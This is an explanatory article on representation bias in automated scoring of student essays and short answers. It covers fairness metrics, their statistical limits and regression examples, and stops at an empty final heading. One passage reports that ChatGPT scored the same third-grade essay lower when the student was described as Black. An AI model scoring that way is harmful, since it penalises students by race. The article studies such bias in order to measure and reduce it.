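# How unrepresentative training data biases automated scoring of essays and short answers

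## How a scoring model learns from graded responses

Automated scoring is the use of computer programs to grade constructed responses, which are answers that students write rather than choose from a list. These range from one sentence to a full essay. Researchers have worked on automated scoring since the 1960s, and testing companies now use it in high-stakes exams such as the GRE and the TOEFL. The only task of a scoring model, or scorer, is usually to predict the score that a trained human rater would give.

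Most scoring models learn from examples. Developers gather a training sample of responses that people have already graded, then adjust the model until its scores on them come close to the human ones. The make-up of the sample matters because students do not all write alike. A student who is still learning English may put a correct idea into words that few other students would choose. If the sample holds hardly any such answers, the model has little chance to learn to connect them with high scores.

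Whether unusual wording should lower a student's score depends on the construct, the knowledge or skill the test is meant to measure. Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017), in *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, call a test fair when differences in scores come only from differences in the construct. Grammar and style are usually part of the construct for an essay test but usually not for a short science answer, where a spelling mistake should not lower the score.

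### From a student's answer to a machine score

Horbach and Zesch (2019), in *The Influence of Variance in Learner Answers on Automatic Content Scoring*, use answers to a question about voltage to show why a program cannot simply match new answers against a list of correct ones. The teacher's reference answer is "the difference in electrical states between two terminals". One student misspells words, writing "the difference in electrial stat between terminals". Another uses different vocabulary, describing a measurement between the electrical states of a battery's positive and negative terminals. Answers can vary in too many such ways for anyone to list them all in advance.

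A human rater first scores each answer against a scoring guide. Much of the research on unrepresentative samples uses the California Science Test, a state test on which Grade 8 students write some words or sentences and raters give 0, 1 or 2, mostly for correctness. Developers then split thousands of scored answers into separate sets. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical split, with 70% of the responses for training, 15% for deciding when to stop training (the validation set) and 15% for a final test. Once the model passes that test, it can score new students' answers.

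Developers use human scores both to train the model and to evaluate it. But raters tire, and they differ in experience and linguistic background, as Madnani and colleagues point out, which is why important tests often use several raters per response. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, treats each human score as a true score plus an error, and assumes that the errors average out to zero. If they do, a model that minimises its squared error against the noisy scores is still estimating the true ones. The assumption is reasonable for errors caused by fatigue and carelessness, but it fails if raters consistently mark down one group's writing, and the model then learns to do the same.

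### Three kinds of scorer

The oldest kind of scorer works from features that people design. Software turns each response into a list of numbers, such as a word count or a measure of grammatical errors, and a regression finds the weights that best reproduce the human scores. Experts therefore decide what the program measures, while the training sample determines how much each measurement counts. Madnani and colleagues give response length as an example of a feature that can mislead a scorer. Better writers tend to write more, so length nearly always goes with higher human scores, and a regression will give it weight. But length doesn't make an essay good, and a scorer that relies mainly on it will be unfair to people who write good short essays. A developer can at least detect this problem by checking the weight on length.

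A fine-tuned language model needs no hand-built features. The usual choice is BERT, a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of ungraded text. In the set-up of Wang and colleagues, BERT takes in up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each of the scores 0, 1 and 2. The training procedure works through the responses in batches of 16, comparing those probabilities with the human scores and adjusting the network's internal settings to reduce the mismatch. It goes through the training sample up to 20 times, stopping early if accuracy on the validation set no longer improves. Nobody specifies which aspects of an answer matter, so anything in the wording that helps predict the human score in this sample can influence the machine score, whether or not it has to do with science.

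The newest kind is the prompted large language model. The developer writes instructions, typically containing the question and the scoring guide, may add a few graded examples, and asks for a score. This does not change the model's settings. Its standard comes from the instructions and from its original training, mostly on internet text. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, argues that this training is a poor fit for children's writing, because young writers use phonetic spellings and approximate words that a person can decipher but that are rare in the training text. Hardy also gave ChatGPT the same third-grade essay twice, describing the student once as "White" and once as "Black". The first version got 1 point out of 2 and the second got 0. One pair of outputs cannot show how often this happens, but no graded sample was used, so an imbalance in one cannot explain the difference.

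Uto concludes from the literature that prompted models are promising when graded responses are scarce, but that fine-tuned models related to BERT still tend to do better when there are plenty. Hardy pooled 890 results from studies in which language models scored children's answers to the same ten questions. Agreement with human raters was 0.37 lower on average for decoder-only models (the GPT family and its relatives, which predict text one token at a time) than for models with an encoder, such as BERT. That comparison mixes prompted and fine-tuned systems. Its prompted results also come from models no newer than about GPT-4.1, several generations behind those of late 2026, so the size of the gap may well be out of date.

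A shortage of English learners in the graded sample can directly affect a regression or a fine-tuned model, because the sample sets the model's weights. A model prompted without graded examples has no such sample, so if it misjudges a group, the cause must lie in its original training or its instructions.

### Measuring agreement with human raters

The simplest check on a scorer is accuracy, the percentage of responses on which the machine score and the human score match exactly. Accuracy counts a miss of one point and a miss of five points as equally bad. Essay researchers therefore mostly report quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, which differs in two ways. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so that a one-point miss costs 1 and a two-point miss costs 4. It also allows for luck, by comparing the total penalty with the average total that would result from shuffling one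 set of scores at random:

QWK = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

*Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* (Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, 2023) uses two examples to show how strongly quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) depends on the spread of the scores. In the first, the human rater gives three answers 1, 2 and 3, and the machine gives them 2, 1 and 3. The two one-point misses produce a penalty of 2. Randomly shuffling the scores would produce an average penalty of 4, so QWK is 1 − 2/4, or 0.50. In the second, both human and machine give the third answer a 4 instead. The misses are the same, but shuffling would now produce an average penalty of 9.33, and QWK rises to just under 0.79. The paper also cites a common rule that a scorer should reach at least 0.70 before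 anyone uses it alongside human raters, which the second example meets and the first does not.

Even a model that knew every true score would not reach a QWK of 1, because human scores contain errors and the model would sometimes disagree with them. Uto simulated this on a scale from 0 to 10. With fairly noisy raters (errors with a standard deviation of 2 points), the perfect scorer reached a QWK of only 0.89 against the average of two raters, while the two raters agreed with each other at 0.68. A model can therefore exceed the agreement between two humans and still be well below the best achievable QWK.

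None of these figures depends on which students' responses are scored wrongly. In the California data, English learners (students the school system classifies as still learning English) write about 14.2% of the responses, and on the median question 3.76% of their responses earn the top score of 2. In 1,000 responses with those proportions, 142 come from English learners, and about five of those earn a 2. Suppose that human raters gave 400 zeros, 350 ones and 250 twos overall, and that a scorer matches them on every response except those five, to which it gives 0. Its accuracy is 99.5% and its QWK is about 0.98, even though it gives the lowest possible score to every English learner response that earned the highest.

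One remedy is to compute agreement separately for each group, and Madnani and colleagues built a software tool that does this, but the results are less reliable for small groups. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026) found in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* that QWK can become unstable or misleading when data are few or when some scores are much more common than others. Both conditions hold for English learners on many California questions.

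### What a representative sample could mean

People who worry about such errors often ask for representative training data, but "representative" has more than one meaning. In the most familiar sense, each group's share of the sample equals its share of the population. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) traces this usage through the machine learning literature. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, also describe a looser sense, in which the sample holds enough data on every relevant group to make accurate predictions for its members. This may require collecting more data from a small group than its share of the population would provide. Automated scoring also needs enough responses from each group at each score level, which is a stricter requirement. A model trained on hundreds of weak answers by English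 learners and almost no strong ones learns little about what their strong answers look like.

The California test's records sort students into seven categories of English proficiency. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) reduced these to two groups and dropped students of unknown status. The smaller group contained current English learners, including adult learners. The larger group contained students who speak only English, students who were fluent when they started school, and former English learners whom schools had reclassified as fluent. Placing reclassified students in the larger group probably helps explain why top scores are so rare among English learners, since students leave that category as their English becomes strong.

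Some of the test's questions have over 200,000 responses, about 30,000 of them by English learners. Others have around 1,800, with about 200 by English learners. The shares are similar, and an ordinary random sample of either would be reasonably representative of the students who answered. But a sample from a small question would often include very few top-scoring responses by English learners. On the five large questions that Wang and colleagues chose, English learners produced between 713 and 3,658 top-scoring responses per question. Among questions with about 200 English learner responses, roughly 60% had ten or fewer top-scoring ones. If developers use 60% of such a question's data for training, the training set contains at most six of these responses, and the final test set contains perhaps two or three, too few to tell whether the model scores them properly.

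Equalising the groups' shares would not necessarily fix this. If a developer discarded other students' responses until English learners made up half the sample, the sample would still contain the same six.

### Representation bias

This problem is usually called representation bias. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) says it arises when the data used to develop a model contain too little of some part of the population the model will be used on, so that it generalises poorly to that part. The paper distinguishes this from selection bias in the statistical sense, where the sample's distribution differs from the population's. A group that makes up 5% of the population also makes up about 5% of a perfect random sample, but the model is still likely to be less reliable for that group. A California sample can therefore match its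 population exactly and still have representation bias.

In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) sort the biases of AI systems into three categories. Statistical and computational biases come from unrepresentative samples and from the workings of algorithms, and can arise without anyone being prejudiced. Human biases are systematic errors in people's judgement. Systemic biases come from institutions whose ordinary rules and practices favour some social groups over others. Representation bias is a statistical and computational bias, listed under selection and sampling.

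The NIST glossary defines the term more narrowly than Suresh and Guttag do, limiting it to non-random sampling of subgroups. A random sample with very few English learners would not qualify. It would be closer to the glossary's "uncertainty bias", where an algorithm favours groups that are better represented in the training data because its predictions about them are less uncertain. The broader definition suits the scoring problem better, since the California shortage does not depend on poor sampling.

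The right fix for a bias depends on its source, which Suresh and Guttag illustrate with a story about two engineers. One finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and adding many more pictures of women to the training data improves it. The other has a model that seldom rates female job candidates as suitable. Adding many more women to its data changes nothing, because the model learns from human ratings and the new ratings are biased in the same way as the old ones. A scorer trained on California answers could have either problem. Adding responses from English learners would help if the training data had too few of them, but not if raters had marked down those students' phrasing, because the new responses would be scored just as unfairly.

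## What it means for a scorer to misjudge a group

Human raters may give English learners lower scores than other students, so a scoring model that does the same is not necessarily wrong. The gap in the machine scores should be compared with the gap in the human scores for the same responses. The invented averages below, on a scale from 0 to 2, show one scorer that matches the human gap, one that widens it and one that creates a gap where the human scores have none.

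| | Human: English learners | Human: other students | Human gap | Machine: English learners | Machine: other students | Machine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Widens | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Creates | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The copying scorer has a gap of 0.4 points, but human raters would have given English learners the same average. The scorer in the bottom row has a gap of only 0.1 points, but all of it comes from the machine.

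Human scores can differ between groups even when the raters are unbiased. Madnani and colleagues explain that test developers expect some differences because social, economic and educational resources are unequally distributed. Their example is an English test on which people whose native language uses the Roman alphabet have an advantage, which is allowable because reading that alphabet is part of understanding English. A gap large enough to have practical consequences should still be investigated, in case it was caused by something the test isn't meant to measure.

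All the measures in this section treat human scores as the standard, so they show only the bias the machine adds. If raters had marked down English learners' phrasing, comparing machine scores with human scores would not reveal it.

### Comparing average scores

The mean score gap is the difference between two groups' average scores. Wang and colleagues compute it for both the machine scores and the human scores, then subtract the human gap from the machine gap. The result is 0 for the copying scorer in the table and 0.1 for each of the others.

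Subtracting one group's average scoring error from another's does not show which group's scores moved. A scorer that gives other students 0.1 points too much produces the same difference as one that gives English learners 0.1 points too little. Errors within a group can also cancel out. If a scorer lowers ten English learners' answers from 2 to 1 and raises ten others from 0 to 1, the group's average stays the same.

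The standardised mean difference (SMD) looks at one group at a time:

SMD = (group's average machine score − group's average human score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If the standard deviation is 0.7, the fall from 0.6 to 0.5 in the table's middle row is an SMD of −0.14. That is beyond the usual warning level of ±0.1, which Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed in 2012. In *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*, Johnson and McCaffrey (2023) note that the SMD was the only one of the four fairness checks in that proposal with a numerical threshold, and that in their experience it is the most commonly used. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) likewise describes the SMD as typically the only analysis that developers perform or report for each group.

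An SMD near zero is weak evidence that a scorer works well, since it too depends only on averages. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) mentions a test question with an SMD of 0.01 across all responses and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.86, both of which would normally be good enough for real use. Yet the machine scores predicted the true scores poorly, with a squared error only 25% smaller than if every response had received the average score.

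Researchers also use "SMD" for two slightly different calculations. Some divide the raw difference by a standard deviation, as above. Others first convert the human and machine scores to standard units, using each set's own mean and standard deviation, and then subtract. This conversion removes any overall harshness or leniency, but it can change the size and even the sign of a group's result.

### Three measures of scoring error

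*The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications* (Loukina, Madnani and Zechner, 2019) replaces the single SMD with three measures. All three use the error on each response, which is the machine score minus the human score.

*Overall score accuracy* means that the average squared error is the same for every group. Squaring removes the sign of each error, so this measure cannot distinguish a group that is scored too low from one that is scored too high.

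*Overall score difference* tests whether the average signed error is the same for every group. It is similar to the SMD and has the same weakness, since errors in opposite directions cancel out.

*Conditional score difference* compares the machine's scoring errors for people from different groups who received the same human score. It comes closest to capturing the complaint that a scorer misjudges equally good answers that are written differently. Loukina and colleagues calculate it with a regression that estimates one shift per group for the whole scale, so scores that are too low for a group's strong answers could still be canceled out by scores that are too high for its weak ones. They also plot the average machine score at each human score level, which would reveal that pattern.

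The percentage reported for each measure shows how much of the variation in the errors is explained by group membership. A value of 0% means the groups do not differ on that measure.

### Bias amplification at the top score

None of these measures concentrates on strong students, who have the most to lose if a scorer fails to recognise good answers in unfamiliar wording. Wang and colleagues therefore measure bias amplification for the top score alone. They take the share of each group that receives a 2, and define the gap as the other students' share minus the English learners' share. Then:

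bias amplification = gap in the machine scores − gap in the human scores

A positive value means that the machine widens the gap, and a negative value means that it narrows it.

The definition splits neatly into two kinds of mistake. Within a group, the responses with a human score of 2 consist of those that also get a 2 from the machine and those that the machine wrongly lowers. The responses with a machine score of 2 consist of the same shared set and those that the machine wrongly raises. The shared set drops out when one share is subtracted from the other:

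machine's top-score share − human top-score share = share wrongly raised − share wrongly lowered

Doing this for both groups and taking the difference gives:

bias amplification = (raised, other students − raised, English learners) + (lowered, English learners − lowered, other students)

The model can therefore widen the gap by scoring more of the other students' answers too high, by scoring more of the English learners' answers too low, or both. The scorer in the earlier example is right on all 1,000 responses except the five top-scoring ones by English learners, which it scores too low. There are 142 English learner responses, so its bias amplification is 5/142, or about 0.035.

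But every term in the breakdown is a share of all the group's responses, so the measure can mislead when top scores are much rarer in one group. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 responses from each group, 300 of the other students' responses and 40 of the English learners' have top scores. A scorer wrongly lowers 30 of the 300 and 20 of the 40. It misses top English learner responses five times as often (50% against 10%), but lowers only 2% of all English learner responses, compared with 3% of the rest. If it raises no other responses to the top score, its bias amplification is −0.01, which looks like a small improvement in fairness.

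Bias amplification can also be positive when a scorer treats equal answers equally. Suppose that 400 of the other students and 260 of the English learners have a human score of 1, and that a lenient scorer raises a tenth of all ones to twos, regardless of who wrote them. It raises the scores of 40 of the other students and 26 English learners, which gives a bias amplification of 0.014. That is within the range Wang and colleagues measured on the California test (0.007 to 0.016). Interpreting a positive value therefore requires checking which answers the scorer got wrong.

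### A simulated scorer that is blind to native language

Loukina and colleagues tested the measures on scorers they had designed with known levels of fairness. They used 26,710 responses to a test of spoken English from 4,452 people, with 742 native speakers each of Arabic, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Human raters had scored each response from 1 to 4. Because each language had the same number of speakers, a shortage of speakers from one group could not explain any differences.

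One simulation of a good but imperfect scorer added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each response's human score, then fitted a regression that predicted the human score from the noisy one. The predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.83. Although the procedure did not use speakers' native languages, the standardized mean difference (SMD) was −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers. The usual limit of 0.1 would therefore flag the scorer as unfair to German speakers and too generous to Japanese speakers.

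Human raters gave the two groups very different scores. German speakers averaged 3.35, and 41% of their responses earned a 4. Japanese speakers averaged 2.29, and 63% of their responses earned a 1 or a 2. A regression with imperfect information predicts scores that are closer to the overall average than the human scores are. This lowers the predicted scores of a group that does well and raises those of a group that does badly.

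Algebra that Johnson and McCaffrey give for scorers of this kind predicts the size of the effect. When human scores count as true scores, it reduces to:

SMD = (correlation − 1) × (group's human average − overall human average) ÷ standard deviation of human scores

German speakers were about 0.79 standard deviations above the overall average, so the formula gives them an SMD of −0.17 × 0.79, or −0.13. Japanese speakers were about 0.62 below the average, which gives them an SMD of +0.11. The formula also fits the other simulations. A scorer with less noise and a correlation of 0.97 had an SMD of −0.02 for German speakers, while one that assigned random numbers had an SMD of −0.78. A scorer that doesn't take language into account would need a correlation of about 0.87 to keep German speakers within the 0.1 limit.

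Loukina and colleagues confirmed the explanation by sampling 450 test responses per language so that every group had the same mix of human scores. The standardized mean differences (SMDs) for the blind scorers all fell below 0.02 in absolute value, but they stayed high for a deliberately unfair scorer that used only a person's native country and the country where they took the test.

The same effect could hide a problem for English learners. Where their human scores are low on average, an imprecise scorer will tend to score them slightly too high. If it also penalises their phrasing, the two errors can offset each other, and the SMD may look acceptable.

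### Results for a real speech scorer

The same team then applied the measures to an automated speech scorer. It used 77 features of delivery and language, such as fluency and grammar, but none of content, which the human raters also considered. Madnani and colleagues point out that such an omission may make a scorer unfair to a group if groups differ on the missing skill.

Loukina and colleagues trained three versions of a scorer. The first used all the features and all the speakers, and the second consisted of six separate models, one per native language. The third used only the 34 features that did not differ noticeably between language groups at the same human score. The table compares these versions with three of the simulated scorers. The last three columns show what percentage of the variation in the errors native language explains, and a dash means that the effect was not statistically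 significant.

| Scorer | Correlation with human scores | Overall score accuracy | Overall score difference | Conditional score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: random numbers | 0.00 | 2.0 | 18.9 | – |
| Simulated: blind, noise 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 5.8 | – |
| Simulated: countries only | 0.44 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 20.7 |
| Real: all features | 0.71 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| Real: one model per language | 0.72 | 0.3 | – | 13.5 |
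| Real: 34 features | 0.67 | 0.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The simulated scorer that uses only a person's country does almost perfectly on the overall score difference. It gives each person roughly the average score for their country, which is about right for each group but unfair to anyone who differs from the average. The conditional score difference detects this problem, but it does not flag random scores.

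Among the real scorers, the version with one model per language had the smallest overall score difference but the largest conditional one. Each of its models pulls predictions towards its own group's average, so two equally good speakers can get different scores because of their native languages. Removing the suspect features halved the conditional difference but more than doubled the overall one.

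The choice of measure changes which group seems to benefit. The all-features scorer gave German speakers 0.11 points too little overall relative to Spanish speakers, but 0.16 points too much when comparing people with the same human score. Japanese speakers showed no significant overall difference from Spanish speakers, but at the same human score they got 0.33 points less on a four-point scale, the largest gap in the data.

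But some of that gap may come from the human raters. Johnson and McCaffrey object to this kind of conditional comparison because a single human score contains error. Japanese speakers average much lower than German speakers, so more of their 3s are probably responses worth a 2 that got a generous rater. More of the German speakers' 3s are probably worth a 4. Among speakers who all received a 3, a machine that tracked true quality would therefore score the Japanese speakers lower and look biased.

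A rough calculation suggests that this matters a great deal here. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.66, which implies that error made up about 42% of the variance in human scores within a language group. At the same human score, the true scores of two groups therefore still differ by about 42% of the difference between their averages. The scores from a machine as accurate as the real one would show about three quarters of that remaining difference. Even if the machine ignored language background, it would appear to favour German speakers over Spanish speakers by about 0.14 points (the reported figure was 0.16) and to penalise Japanese speakers by about 0.20 (reported as 0.33). If rater error is similar in every group, it could account for nearly all the German result and over half the Japanese one. Matching the groups on human scores does not solve this, because their true scores would still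 differ.

Johnson and McCaffrey correct for rater error with an errors-in-variables regression. Developers have a second rater score a sample of the responses, use the disagreements to estimate how large the errors are, and adjust the comparison accordingly. The method still assumes that the raters as a whole are unbiased.

### Why one scorer cannot meet every definition

The overall and conditional measures also conflict in the simulation. The blind scorer lowered the German speakers' average from 3.35 to 3.16 and, by the same arithmetic, raised the Japanese speakers' average from 2.29 to about 2.43. A developer could restore both averages by adding 0.19 points to every German speaker's score and subtracting 0.14 from every Japanese speaker's. This would correct the overall difference but create a conditional one, because a German speaker and a Japanese speaker who performed equally well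 would get scores 0.33 points apart.

The blind scorer is also less accurate for a group with many very high or very low scores, because its errors are larger at the ends of the scale. Loukina and colleagues conclude that all three measures can be equal across groups only if the machine scores are perfect or the groups have the same distribution of human scores. Even the simulated scorer with a correlation of 0.97 failed on the overall score difference.

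Johnson and McCaffrey discuss two further definitions from machine learning. *Independence* requires every group to have the same distribution of machine scores. They reject it for testing, as do Loukina and colleagues, because it would force scores to be equal even where skills differ. *Sufficiency* requires people with the same machine score to have the same true score on average, whichever group they belong to. This matters to a university that sees only the machine score. The simulated blind scorer does not meet this requirement. Among people with the same machine score, German speakers have higher true scores on average than Japanese speakers, because the scorer has moved both groups' scores towards the middle.

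Which definition should take priority depends on how the scores are used. Loukina and colleagues suggest that equal accuracy may be enough if nobody compares scores across countries. In a high-stakes international test, they consider a conditional difference unacceptable. The choice of definition also affects how developers try to fix the problem. The blind scorer would lower German speakers' results, but studying how German speakers talk would not help, because the scorer needs to be more accurate in general.

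The conditional score difference, preferably corrected for rater error, is the most relevant measure for testing whether scarce training data leads a scorer to misjudge unfamiliar writing. A group's average can change because of imprecision alone.

### Why tests on small groups miss real bias

A fixed limit such as 0.1 does not account for the number of responses behind the estimate. For example, a California question with 200 responses by English learners might have 40 of them in the test set. If the scorer correlates with human raters at 0.83, the differences between machine and human scores, measured in standard units, have a standard deviation of about 0.58. The average of 40 such differences has a standard error of about 0.09, nearly as large as the limit. An unbiased scorer would therefore exceed the limit by chance in roughly 28% of such test sets.

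Significance tests guard against false alarms of this kind, but they often fail to detect real bias in a small group. If the true SMD for English learners were −0.1, a standard test on 40 responses would detect it about 19% of the time. Raising this detection rate, called the test's statistical power, to the conventional 80% would take about 270 English learner responses in the test set. If a fifth of the data goes to testing, that means over 1,300 English learner responses in total.

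Statistical power is even lower for top-scoring English learners, because a typical test set includes three or fewer of them. Suppose a scorer wrongly lowers the scores of 10% of other students' top answers and 50% of English learners'. With three English learner answers, the scorer would have to get at least two wrong for the difference to be statistically significant, which would happen only half the time. One time in eight, it would score all three correctly and show no sign of the bias.

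A non-significant result on a small group is therefore poor evidence of fairness. Reporting a range of plausible values shows the uncertainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes replacing fixed limits with tests that adjust to group size, including a Bayesian test that produces such a range for small groups. These tests check for violations of statistical parity, which is the independence requirement, so anyone using them on exam scores would need to adapt them first. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) also bases its fairness measures on hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, and finds that this encourages developers to collect more data.

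In large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Johnson and McCaffrey tested a scorer on about 18,500 responses to each of two reading questions. On the first question, both of their tests showed highly significant unfairness, although the largest difference between any two ethnic groups was only 0.047 points on a three-point scale. On the second question, one test was highly significant and the other was not significant (p = 0.13), so even a sample that large did not guarantee a clear answer.

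To study scarcity, researchers need to make a group rare in the training data but not too rare to test. Wang and colleagues did this for their five large questions by training on 1% of the available training data and keeping the full test sets. Each test set had roughly a hundred or more top-scoring responses by English learners.

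## How the larger group sets the scoring rule

The argument that a shortage of English learners in the training sample leads to unfair scores has five steps:

1. Training selects the model with the lowest average error over all the training responses.
2. Each group counts towards that average in proportion to its share of the sample.
3. The groups express equally good answers differently.
4. One model cannot fit both ways of writing.
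5. The model therefore fits the larger group's writing and misjudges the smaller group's.

Wang and colleagues make a version of this argument for the California test, drawing on general research about machine learning with unequal groups. The claims about averages and shares follow from how developers train scorers. Whether the groups write differently depends on the students, and whether one model can handle both groups depends on the model.

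### Splitting the average by group

Average-loss training, known technically as empirical risk minimisation, starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the human score on one response. Suppose a sample of n responses has n_A from group A and n_B from group B. Adding up the losses one group at a time gives:

average loss = (n_A ÷ n) × A's average loss + (n_B ÷ n) × B's average loss

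A neural network lowers this average in small steps. At each step the training program computes the gradient, a list of how quickly the loss changes as each setting of the model changes, and moves the settings in the opposite direction. Rates of change add up just as losses do, so the gradient splits in the same way:

gradient = (n_A ÷ n) × A's average gradient + (n_B ÷ n) × B's average gradient

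On the California test, the English learners' average gradient therefore has a weight of 0.142, compared with 0.858 for the other students' average gradient. Top-scoring answers by English learners have a weight of about 0.005 on the median question, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these answers contribute almost nothing to training.

That is too strong, because a group's pull on the model is its weight multiplied by its gradient, and the gradient grows with the error. With the loss function they use, a response pulls about ten times as hard when the model gives its correct score a probability of 1% as when it gives that score 90%. As the model improves on common responses, their gradients shrink, and the rare responses it still gets wrong have more influence on training. If training continues until the two groups' pulls cancel, the English learners' average gradient must be about six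 times as large as the other students' (0.858 ÷ 0.142), unless the model fits both groups so well that both gradients are zero.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss that hides a high loss for a small group. In one of their examples, everyone in one group has the value −1, everyone in the other has the value 1, and the model predicts a single number for all of them. If the loss is the squared distance, the average loss is lowest at 0 when the groups are the same size, and at −0.8 when 90% of people are at −1. A prediction of −0.8 gives the large group a loss of 0.04 and the small group a loss of 3.24.

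The outcome is harsher if the loss is the plain distance, because the best choice then jumps to −1 as soon as that group has any majority. A scorer that outputs the most probable score behaves similarly. Suppose a phrase is worth 1 point when most students write it, but English learners use it to express an idea worth 2. If 60% of the training responses with that phrase earned a 1 and 40% earned a 2, the scorer gives a 1 every time.

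Hashimoto and colleagues focused mainly on feedback over time, in which people stop using a product that serves them badly, so the next training sample contains even fewer of them. This matters less for a compulsory state test, since students cannot leave if the scorer is inaccurate.

### A regression with two ways of writing

A regression example shows what happens when a model cannot fit both groups. Every response has a true quality q, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in each group. The model's only feature is x, which might measure use of standard scientific vocabulary. In group A, x equals q. Members of group B use less of this vocabulary in equally good answers, so for them x equals q − 1.

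The groups have the same average quality, which rules out the pull towards the overall average that made the blind speech scorer look unfair to German speakers. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that this pull tends to affect a smaller group more, because the overall average is closer to the larger group's average.

Let p be B's share of the sample. The difference between the groups adds p(1 − p) to the variance of x, while the covariance of x and q stays at 1. The regression of q on x is therefore:

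slope = 1 ÷ (1 + p(1 − p))

predicted quality = slope × (x + p)

The errors below are averages of predicted quality minus true quality.

| B's share | Slope | A's average error | B's average error | Mean squared error | Gap between equally good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.917 | +0.09 | −0.83 | 0.083 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.800 | +0.40 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

When B makes up 10% of the training sample, the model under-scores B, on average, by nine times as much as it over-scores A. The errors of a regression with an intercept always average to zero over the training sample, so the ratio of the two groups' average errors is the inverse of the ratio of their shares.

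Balancing the sample halves B's error, but A's error grows by most of that amount. The gap between the scores of equally good answers from the two groups, shown in the last column, shrinks only from 0.92 to 0.80. Balancing also makes the scorer look worse overall. The balanced model has a mean squared error of 0.20 in each group, and so 0.20 overall, while the unbalanced model has 0.083 in a population that is 10% B. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would choose the unbalanced model, which under-scores B by 0.83.

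A larger sample would not help if B's share stayed at 10%. A million responses would lead to the same line as a hundred, apart from random variation in the smaller sample, because x alone cannot show whether a low value comes from a weak answer or from B's way of writing.

This argument implies that a scorer will misjudge the smaller group, but the direction of the error depends on the feature. If x measured length, and B's members needed more words to express the same idea, the model would score them too high.

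### When the model can detect the style

Now suppose the scorer has a second feature, s, which is 1 for a response in B's style and 0 for one in A's. True quality then equals x + s in both groups. A regression can learn this rule whatever B's share is, and the bias disappears.

The remaining error is random error in the estimate of B's correction, the amount to add for B's style. If the human scores contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and A's responses are plentiful, the standard error of that correction is about 0.5 ÷ √n_B. This is 0.11 with 20 responses from B, 0.035 with 200 and 0.016 with 1,000. Even with 20 responses, it is far smaller than B's error of 0.83 without the second feature.

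The number of responses from B now matters more than B's share of the total. With 200 of 400 responses from B, the standard error is about 0.056. With 200 of 20,000, it falls to 0.036, even though B's share drops from 50% to 1%, because the extra responses from A help estimate the parts of the rule that the groups have in common.

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, prove a general version of this result for a regression in which two groups share all feature weights but have different intercepts. A group's expected squared error is the noise variance times (1 + 1/n_g), plus a term that depends on the total sample size, where n_g is the number of training examples from that group. In real writing, style markers are less reliable than s. If only some of B's responses contain the marker, the model will still misjudge many of those that don't.

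Share becomes important again if something limits how far the model can use the marker. Developers often add a penalty on large weights to the average loss, to stop the model from fitting random quirks of the sample. Suppose that the regression already has the right weight on x and only has to learn the correction c, whose true value is 1. It then minimises p(1 − c)² + λc², where λ is the strength of the penalty, and the result is:

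c = p ÷ (p + λ)

With λ at 0.05, the model learns 91% of the correction when group B makes up 50% of the training data, 67% when it makes up 10%, and 17% when it makes up 1%. Adding more responses from B does not change these percentages unless it changes B's share.

Stopping training early has a similar effect, because the gradient for a group's correction c is also proportional to the group's share p. If training stops when a group with a 50% share would have 90% of its correction, a group with a 10% share has 37% and one with a 1% share has less than 5%. In Wang and colleagues' set-up, validation responses determine when training stops, and students other than English learners wrote most of them.

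Which group a model favours can depend on how widely each group's inputs are spread, as well as on each group's share of the training data. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) worked out the full course of training for a simple linear classifier with two groups that follow different rules. In the simplest version, the classifier at first improves fastest on the group with the more widely spread inputs, and share matters only late in training. With small training steps, the final model favours the group with the larger product of share and standard deviation. It would favour a group with a 10% share over one with 90% only if the smaller group's standard deviation were more than nine times as large.

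Equal shares do not guarantee equal accuracy either. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) compared one penalised regression for both groups with a separate regression for each. Test error could differ more between the groups under the joint model than under the separate models, even when the groups were the same size. The strength of the penalty and the length of training affected the result, and adding parameters did not always close the gap.

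### Flexible networks can fit every group and still fail

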